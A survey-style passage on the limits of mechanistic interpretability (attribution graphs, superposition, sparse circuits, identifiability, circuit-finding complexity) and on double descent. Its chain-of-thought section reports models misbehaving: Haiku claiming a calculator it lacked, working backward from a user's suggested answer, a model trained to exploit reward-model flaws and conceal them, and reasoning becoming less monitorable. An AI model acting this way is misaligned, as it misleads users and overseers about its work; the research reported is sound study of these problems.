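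Part of the problem is reconstruction error, which on a normalised scale was 21.7% for the largest Haiku transcoder and about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Error nodes, which represent this error, have no incoming arrows, so a route can't be traced back past one. On one example prompt, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the input. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a later open-source library, reports about 80% for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Tracing can be much harder on unusual prompts. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

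Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they also leave out why the model attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why attention went there, which is presumably that the earlier name also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not how the model identified that option as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. This is harder than explaining a perceptron because a query and a key act together, so the attribution is to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

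The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's absence can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why it made up an answer about someone, a researcher would have to know to look for these missing features.

An accurate transcoder could still use different steps from the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that comparing outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms whose outputs match in every test. Cross-layer transcoders are especially vulnerable to this problem because an early feature can write directly to a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small logical network whose true circuit was known, and found that they could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step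 circuits. On one prompt, the cross-layer design shortened the average path through the graph from 3.7 steps to 2.3. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may omit steps that the original model uses.

Interventions are therefore an important check on the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the sizes of the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. The agreement was reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. The procedure guarantees some of this agreement, because it holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Changes in the model's final answer are better evidence because the procedure does not guarantee that they will match.

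### Computing in superposition

Networks can carry out computations in superposition as well as store features that way. Suppose a layer has to recognise eight correct pairs of countries and capitals, such as France and Paris. It could have one unit per pair, but six units are enough. Give each pair its own three-digit binary code, and for each digit use one unit for the codes with a 0 in that place and another for the codes with a 1. Each unit computes

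ReLU(country + capital − 1)

where "country" is 1 if the country belongs to the unit's group and 0 otherwise, and likewise for "capital". France and Paris have the same code, so three units are active, one for each digit. France and Rome have codes that differ in at least one digit, so at most two are active. The next layer can tell correct pairs from incorrect ones by checking whether the total exceeds 2.5.

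With twenty units, the same method recognises 1,024 pairs. No single unit represents the pair France and Paris, and each unit helps recognise half of the pairs. Ablating one unit would therefore damage hundreds of facts at once, and anyone looking for the circuit that recognises the capital of France would find units that are also used for every other country.

### Connections that nobody needs

Superposition also creates accidental connections between features. The pentagon network represents five features in two dimensions and is meant to connect each feature to its own output. Multiplying out its weights shows that each feature has a connection of 1.447 to its own output, 0.447 to the outputs of its two neighbours and −1.171 to the other two. Twenty of the 25 connections are accidental, and some are almost as strong as the useful ones. Without those twenty, the network would reproduce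 any combination of full-strength features exactly, but training can't remove them one by one because only ten stored numbers determine all 25 connections.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and describe them as essentially noise, which makes the loss worse or at least does not improve it. An attribution graph for a single prompt avoids many of them by leaving out inactive features. A global analysis, which would describe the model's behaviour on all inputs, has to deal with every connection, or about 450 trillion pairs for 30 million features. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game were to features with no clear relation to games.

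One remedy is to give less weight to connections between features that are rarely active together. This made the list for the game feature much easier to understand. However, two features may never be active together because one suppresses the other, in which case this remedy hides an important connection.

Olah and colleagues suspect that people who want to know whether a model behaves as its developers intended can mostly ignore interference weights, since training did not select them for a purpose. They are not fully convinced, and they present the note as very preliminary. Interference weights still affect outputs, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. An analysis that leaves these weights out might describe a model's normal behaviour well but miss how an attacker could make it misbehave. Olah and colleagues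 think the possibility of global analysis may depend on whether interference weights can be ignored.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives some evidence from a trained one-layer transformer. The researchers rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. On the direct route from the token "IN" to the next token, the strongest connection favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection could only make the model's predictions worse, but it did little harm because other routes outweighed it.

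The researchers could remove the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output and raise the loss by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. Sorting connections by size would not have worked, since helpful and harmful ones occurred across the whole range of sizes. These results support ignoring most connections, but the remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million, far more than the number of parameters in the very small network they describe. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would shorten the description.

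### Networks trained to be easier to read

Developers could instead train a network to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread a concept over many units.

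They then gave the models twenty simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss. Deleting a circuit from the full model badly hurt the model's performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

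The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

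Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, while one in 10 gives 0.1, so a long nested list can look less nested than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would underestimate the depth of long nested lists. Predicting a new failure tests an explanation much more strongly than reproducing the behaviour it came from. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

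Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the approach to reach the most capable systems. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed a sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the wrong mark. This is promising, but they tested it on only two simple tasks.

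The small circuits may also be less accurate than they look. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeated the work on short English sentences and again found smaller circuits in sparse models on most tasks. But the search method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The circuit for the equivalent sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", had around 10 nodes.

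In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The search often found a circuit that used the second method and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. This failure comes from the search rather than from sparse training. The replication also switched off unused units by setting them to zero instead of their average value, which may have made the problem worse.

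Sparse training seems to make single weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparsely trained models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in dense models. Removing weights from a network after dense training may not have the same benefit. In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) examined image models pruned in this way and found no systematic gain in interpretability.

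### Whether written reasoning avoids the problem

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this text is far easier than tracing circuits. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so some of the computation passes through the text. But the model still computes each word internally, and the text may not include everything that influenced it.

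When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its answer to the sum showed the same parallel routes as before and no sign of this method. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. However, Haiku gave this explanation after it had answered, and reasoning written before an answer is more likely to affect it.

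Lindsey and colleagues also studied reasoning of that kind. When Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, its graph showed it using the square root of 64, as it had written. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The graph showed what looked like a guess and no real calculation.

In a third case, the user suggested that the final answer to a longer problem was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had got this by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently arrived at the new suggestion, while on the square-root problem it always reached the correct answer. This test needs no access to the model's internals, so anyone can use it to check whether a hint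 affects the reasoning. These examples show that written reasoning can be misleading, but not how often it is, because they cover only a few artificial problems and one small model from 2024.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its answers. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and had penalised it for mentioning those flaws. The model learned not to disclose them when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, including ones where the flaws were irrelevant. In one case, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the unwanted behaviour from about 48% to 12%. Lindsey and colleagues knew what to look for, so their task was easier than auditing a model whose hidden aims, if any, are unknown.

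In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that reading it is a less reliable way to notice what the model is doing. This can happen even if the reasoning contains nothing false. A more capable model might do more of the work internally before it writes each word, so a reader of the text would see fewer of the steps.

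## Whether a network has one correct and short explanation

Better tools may overcome some of these difficulties, such as missing features and tangled graphs. But interpretability might also be limited in principle, however good the tools become. The argument for this has three premises, which come from different researchers:

1. Several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well.
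2. Finding a good explanation takes an impractical amount of computation.
3. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out things that matter.

There is good evidence for a version of each premise, but these versions are too weak to show that the whole project must fail.

### Many explanations for one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under given assumptions, allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation passes the tests researchers use. There is some reason to doubt that explanations are identifiable, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries of features.

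In the exclusive-or network, the hidden unit h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. We can read it as "at least one input is on", treating 1 and 2 alike. The output is then on when at least one input is on but not both. We can also read h₁ as "exactly one input is on", treating 0 and 2 alike. In that case h₁ already computes exclusive-or, and the output only copies it. Both readings are correct for all four inputs, but they predict different results when we intervene by copying h₁'s value of 2 from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0). The "at least one" reading predicts that the output will be on, while the "exactly one" reading predicts that it will be off. The output is 2, which counts as on.

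More than one explanation of a network can pass an interventional test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive-or, then checked every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Next, they looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the units' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also took two candidate algorithms, searched the network for places where interventions had the effects that each algorithm predicted, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

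Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because adding an idle unit to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation would remove many of the extras, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. Exclusive-or is also an easy task, and they found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more, which should rule out more explanations, but it is also far larger, which should add some. It is unclear which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models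 should show why.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Matching a network to a candidate algorithm relies on the idea of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables in such a way that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. To test this for a variable V, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and swaps the part of a layer that is supposed to represent V:

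h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the entries for V taken from φ(s))

Here h and s are the layer's activations on the two inputs, and φ is an invertible function called the alignment map. The network then continues from h′. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm would. Researchers usually restrict φ to linear maps, in practice rotations of the activation space, and train to find the rotation with the best score.

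Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test rules out almost nothing without this restriction. If φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and can produce every possible output. Roughly, the proof works because a swap usually creates a combination of entries that no real input produces. φ⁻¹ can then send that combination to any activations, including ones that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, so the match comes from φ rather than from the network.

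Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. Their candidate algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which the names reappeared. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, the flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. The best rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

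Researchers can make the test informative again by allowing only rotations, which assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. This assumption still permits a circular feature like the day of the week, which lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate if the researcher swaps two numbers together. Researchers can also test the map on new inputs. The flexible map did badly on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. They can run the same search on an untrained network and discount any matches they find there, or penalise complicated maps, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Their theorem therefore does not undermine every causal claim about a network, but we can learn little from a high score unless we know which maps the researchers allowed and how well the winning map worked on new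 inputs.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A researcher who wants the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output can't try every set of units, because there are far too many. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding this circuit is NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons, even if it has to work on only one input. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

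Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. It is also hard to find a small set of units whose removal changes the output, or a small set to patch. Finding the smallest circuit that works on every possible input is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look right on a set of test inputs and then fail on others.

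Some more modest goals are easy. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and has at least one known breaking point, a unit whose removal makes the circuit fail, but its other units may be superfluous. One can find such a circuit by removing units one at a time until the output changes. The units present just before the change form the circuit, and the last one removed is the breaking point. For a thousand units, this takes at most a thousand runs. Checking whether a few suspected components back each other up, as in the OR network, is also practical. Ten components have only 1,024 combinations to remove, however large the rest of the network is.

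NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works on every network, including contrived ones, but trained networks might be easier. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-hard, yet software solves many practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues show that the single-input circuit problem can be translated into this problem. They doubt that trained networks have a helpful structure, because existing search methods often return circuits that contain unnecessary units or fail on new inputs. These failures are some evidence, but they could be due to the methods as much as the networks. Developers can also change the structure, as OpenAI's researchers did with sparse training. Others are working on the search methods, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

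### Whether a paragraph can explain a terabyte

In their 2025 AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an explanation could be both short and complete. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a much simpler model might have done the same job. A summary of the main patterns would be easier to write but would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

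This argument is convincing if the explanation has to be a complete description. Suppose a network has memorised a million random ten-digit phone numbers. They contain about 4 megabytes of information, so no paragraph could predict all the network's answers. But a paragraph might still explain how the network looks up a number. If much of a large model's capacity is used to store facts, a description of its mechanisms could be far shorter than a list of its weights.

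A short explanation can cover unusual cases. Researchers used a short account of how a sparse model counts brackets to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. An account of a mechanism can apply to untested inputs, which a summary of typical behaviour may not.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast weather without tracking molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. They point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and infer that the organisation of the components matters more than any one of them. Their essay is partial to this method, since it describes using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Still, linear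 probes can detect harmful requests, which suggests that patterns across many neurons can be useful without a detailed account of the mechanism.

Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have well-tested equations that relate temperature, pressure and wind. Nobody has such equations for the high-level properties of a neural network, so the comparison with weather makes this approach look better supported than it is. Like a short mechanism, a direction for honesty is a compressed description, so it can miss unusual cases.

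### A chip that people already understand

If researchers keep failing to explain a system, there may be no explanation to find, or they may be using the wrong methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that people understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. With an accurate simulation of the chip, they could record from or remove any of its 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

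When they removed the transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped some games but not others. A few removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but those transistors are not specialised for that game. They carry out simple operations like addition.

Other methods produced similar results. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of the whole chip with six components, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Finding these signals does not explain how the chip processes information.

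An engineering student would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to combine numbers held in registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy.

Standard methods can therefore fail on a system that has a good, fairly short explanation, so disappointing results with neural networks do not show that the networks lack one. The study also gives the top-down approach little support, because its summary of the whole chip fell well short of an explanation too. However, people designed the chip in modules, and training may not give a network a comparable hierarchy. Jonas and Kording could also run only whole games, and they think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.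 Interpretability researchers can often have a network do this, as they did when studying addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Explanations that are already in the network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that neural networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some regularities from its training data, because it can't have memorised answers it never saw. Regularities make short descriptions possible. For example, a record of a pendulum's position over time might fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. On this view, the network's internal computation is already an implicit explanation of its output.

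Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This test is stricter than the one the 85 exclusive-or circuits passed, because a circuit running alone can give the right output with different activations from those in the full network. The network may perform only one computation, even if weaker tests can't identify it. But comparing an explanation's steps with activations requires a rule for translating between them, and the result about alignment maps shows how much can depend on that rule.

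A faithful explanation might also be useless to people, since an exact copy of the network would match every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that compression is not the same as understanding, since a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. They therefore conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true. The way Haiku adds two numbers supports the conjecture, because people could follow the algorithm even though it was unfamiliar. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only a low share of prompts, which counts against the conjecture, although the method might be at fault, as with the chip.

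### Explanations for a purpose

The three premises matter less if the explanation has a specific purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard that requires an explanation only to help people predict or control the network. Under this standard, having several good explanations is harmless. Classical mechanics similarly has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

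The purpose of an explanation still has to be clear enough to test. Both readings of h₁ are equally good for predicting the exclusive-or network's output on its four inputs, but someone who plans to change h₁ needs the "at least one" reading. Similarly, removing the breaking point of a quasi-minimal circuit breaks that circuit when it runs alone, which shows that the unit matters to the circuit. This isn't enough to switch off a behaviour, because the full network may reach the same answer by another route. The most difficult purpose is to guarantee that a model will never do something, because the guarantee has to cover every possible input, including the unusual ones that a short explanation is most likely to leave out.

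## What double descent is and how it arises

Researchers may not be able to guarantee what a network will do on every input, but its average error is much easier to study because they can measure it without understanding how the network works inside. They can train models of different sizes, or on different amounts of data, and compare their test errors. Statisticians long expected the resulting curve to be U-shaped. Double descent departs from this pattern, and researchers can work out exactly why in linear regression.

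### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

A model's test error depends partly on which training examples it happened to get. To isolate this element of chance, imagine drawing many training sets from the same source, fitting the same kind of model to each, and asking all the fitted models about one new input. The bias is the gap between their average prediction and the right answer. The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average. For squared error,

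expected error = bias² + variance + noise

where the noise is the part of the answer that no model could predict. Suppose the right answer is 4, there is no noise, and three fitted models predict 3, 5 and 7. Their average is 5, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67. The sum, 3.67, is also the average of the three squared errors, 1, 1 and 9.

The usual argument for the U-shaped test error curve is that a small model is too rigid to follow the real pattern, so its bias is high, while a large model also fits chance features of its training set, so its variance is high. The best size lies in between. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by fitting polynomials to points from the wavy curve y = 2x + cos(25x). With few terms, the fit misses the waves. As the number of terms approaches the number of points, the fit passes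 through more of the points but swings wildly between them, and the swings depend on which points were in the sample.

They then added more terms, up to 200. The fitted curve still passed through every point, but it swung less, and the test error fell again.

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. In linear regression, n examples give n equations, and a model with d parameters has d unknowns. There is usually no exact solution if d is less than n, exactly one if d equals n, and infinitely many if d is greater than n, so the threshold is at d = n. In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak near this threshold, then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named this pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2019). The term describes only the shape of the curve, so the second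 descent need not end below the lowest point of the first.

### A small example of the peak

Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and a model of the form b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ learns from two examples. Their inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so the right answers are 1 and 1.1, but the second is recorded as 1.2. The only exact fit is b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2. For the new input (0, 1), the model predicts 2 instead of 1. The examples differ only by 0.1 in x₂, so fitting them exactly means setting b₂ to the difference between their recorded answers divided by 0.1, which makes the recording error of 0.1 ten times as large.

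We now add a third feature that is unrelated to the answer and happens to be 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. There are now infinitely many exact fits, and the result depends on which one the learning procedure produces. The standard choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum.

Gradient descent finds this solution on its own if the coefficients start at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients are always a weighted sum of the training inputs, and only one exact fit has that form. If the only training example has input (1, 2) and answer 5, the coefficients move from (0, 0) in the direction (1, 2) and stop at (1, 2). Their squares add up to 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0), which also fits the example exactly.

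In the example with three features, the minimum-norm coefficients are about 1.10, 0.06 and −0.10. The recording error now changes the prediction for the input (0, 1, 0) by only 0.005, because the model can fit the error using the third feature, on which the two examples differ a lot. But the prediction is 0.06, and the right answer is still 1. Adding the useless feature has removed nearly all the variance but introduced bias. The examples contain little information about x₂, so the minimum-norm rule leaves its coefficient close to zero, and would do so even without the recording error.

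### The curve for linear regression

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculate the whole curve. In their simplest case, the d features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The answer is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance s², and the squares of the true weights add up to r². The excess risk is the expected squared difference between the model's prediction and the best possible one, so it leaves out the noise in the test answers. When n and d are both large and g = d/n, it is

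s²g/(1 − g) for g below 1

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g above 1

Below the threshold, the risk consists entirely of variance. Write the training inputs as the rows of a table X, the true weights as β and the noise in the training answers as e, so that the answers are y = Xβ + e. The least-squares coefficients are

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe

The noise averages to zero over many training sets, so there is no bias. If the features are normally distributed, the last term has an expected squared length of s²d/(n − d − 1), which approaches s²g/(1 − g) as n and d grow. With 1,000 examples and s² = 1, the expected squared length is about 1 for 500 parameters and 110 for 990.

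The inverse of XᵀX becomes very large near the threshold because the training inputs hardly vary in some direction. With 1,000 features, 999 examples leave one direction uncovered. A typical 1,000th example has a squared length of about 1,000, but only about 1 of this lies in the missing direction, as Nakkiran (2019) explains with a similar example in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. The model has to estimate the coefficient for that direction from this small component, so noise in the example's label greatly distorts the estimate.

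Above the threshold, the minimum-norm coefficients are a weighted sum of the n d-dimensional training inputs, so on average they capture only a share n/d of the squared length of β. The rest, r²(1 − 1/g), is bias, and it grows with d. The variance shrinks as d grows because the model can spread the noise over more features. An input with d features has a squared length of about d, so fitting noise of size e in one answer takes coefficients with a squared length of only e²/d. If the n inputs were perpendicular, the total variance would be s²n/d, or s²/g. Their slight overlap raises it to s²/(g − 1).

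With s² = 1 and r² = 5, the formulas give:

| g = d/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | about 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review by Huang and Deng (2026), compares the threshold at g = 1 to a phase transition because the risk is infinite there.

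In this case, the second descent reaches a minimum risk of about 3.47, at g = 1.81, and every model with g below 0.77 has a lower risk. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 5, and models above the threshold have a lower risk than that only when g exceeds 1.25. As g increases beyond 1.81, the risk rises back towards 5, because the bias grows faster than the variance shrinks.

The division between bias and variance is partly a convention. Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed and average only over the noise. Nakkiran averages over the inputs too, which at g = 2 moves 1.25 from the bias to the variance but leaves the total at 3.5.

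### Whether the task stays the same

The task in the table changes with g, so the table doesn't compare small and large models on the same problem. The answer depends on all d features, and with n fixed, the problem at g = 2 has four times as many relevant features as the problem at g = 0.5. The smaller model does better partly because its problem is easier.

The formulas do describe a single task if d stays fixed and n varies. With 1,000 parameters, going from 500 examples to 909 lowers g from 2 to 1.1 and triples the excess risk, from 3.5 to about 10.5. Here more data makes the model worse, which is the effect in the title of Nakkiran's note. In his calculation, which also uses 1,000 parameters but less noise, the error first falls as examples are added, then rises to a peak at 1,000 examples and falls from then on.

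To compare models of different sizes on one task, Hastie and colleagues assume that the answer depends on a very large number of features and that a model of size d uses only d of them. Adding features also reduces the part of the answer that the model cannot express. In one version, the features left out account for a share 1/(1 + g)ᵃ of r², so the first features matter more when a is larger. With r² = 5 and s² = 1 as before, a = 1 gives a lowest excess risk of about 4.6, at g = 5.3, and no model below the threshold does better than always predicting zero. With a = 5, the best model is a small one, at g = 0.4, with an excess risk of about 2.2, while the risk above the threshold never falls below about 3.5.

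Large models do best in another case, where every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities. Each additional feature helps average out the measurement noise, so the risk keeps falling as the model grows beyond the threshold. This case may be closer to real data such as images, where many pixels carry overlapping information. Whether the second descent goes lower than the first therefore depends on how the useful information is spread over the features, which we can infer little about from the peak alone.

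### Three conditions for a peak

Schaeffer and colleagues break the error down by direction, without assuming that the features are independent or the noise random. Below the threshold, the error on a new input x is

sum over r of (1/σᵣ) × (x · vᵣ) × (uᵣ · e)

Here vᵣ is a direction in the space of features, and σᵣ, called a singular value, measures how much the training inputs vary along it. The list uᵣ describes how the training examples are spread along that direction, and e now contains the errors the best possible linear model would make on the training answers. Above the threshold, the same sum appears together with the bias term.

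A product is large only if none of its factors is close to zero, so a peak requires three things at once:

- The training inputs vary slightly, but not zero, in some direction.
- New inputs vary substantially in that direction.
- Even the best linear model makes errors on the training answers, and these errors line up with that direction.

All three were present in the example with two features. The training inputs barely differed in x₂, the new input had a large x₂, and one answer was wrong.

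Schaeffer and colleagues tested the conditions on artificial data and three public datasets, on house prices in California, diabetes, and life expectancy. They varied the number of training examples rather than parameters, and the test error of ordinary linear regression peaked sharply at the threshold on every dataset. They then removed one condition at a time. To remove weak directions, they discarded every singular value below a cutoff. To stop new inputs from varying in those directions, they projected the test inputs onto the remaining directions. To eliminate the best model's errors, they fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced the real answers with its predictions. Each change alone removed the peak on every dataset.

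The errors in the last condition don't have to be random. Even the best straight-line fit to a gentle curve misses some points, and these misses can cause a peak just as measurement noise can. Clean labels alone therefore don't rule out a peak in neural networks. For example, other researchers have found double descent without label noise in toy models of superposition.

### Random features, small networks and forests

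Belkin and colleagues looked for the same curve in several other kinds of model, starting with random-feature models, which are close to linear regression. A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The researchers trained such models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, choosing the minimum-norm solution when several fit the data exactly. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the first descent, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

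The size of the output weights followed a similar curve, peaking at the threshold. Belkin and colleagues think this explains the second descent. A larger model can produce more functions that fit the data exactly, including smoother ones with smaller weights, and a procedure biased toward small weights will find them. When they fitted curves through 10 points, the norm of the weights, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000, and the second curve was visibly smoother. On this account, the additional parameters help only because the procedure's inductive bias suits the task. A bias toward smooth functions suits handwritten digits but would work poorly on data that change abruptly.

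They also trained every weight in networks with one hidden layer, using 4,000 digits. Because the network has a separate output for each of the ten digit classes, they expected the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The peak appeared there. Small networks are hard to train reliably, so below the threshold they started each network from the weights of the next smaller one. When they started all the networks from random weights instead, the results varied more, but the peak was still visible.

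The third kind of model was the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Belkin and colleagues increased the number of leaves until a single tree could fit all its training examples, then increased the number of trees, and the error rose and then fell. The horizontal axis therefore shows the number of leaves at first and the number of trees after that, and other researchers dispute whether this counts as a single measure of size.

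### Size, training time and data in modern networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, moved to larger networks and proposed a measure that does not count parameters. The effective model complexity of a training procedure is the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error close to zero, on average:

EMC = max {n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε}

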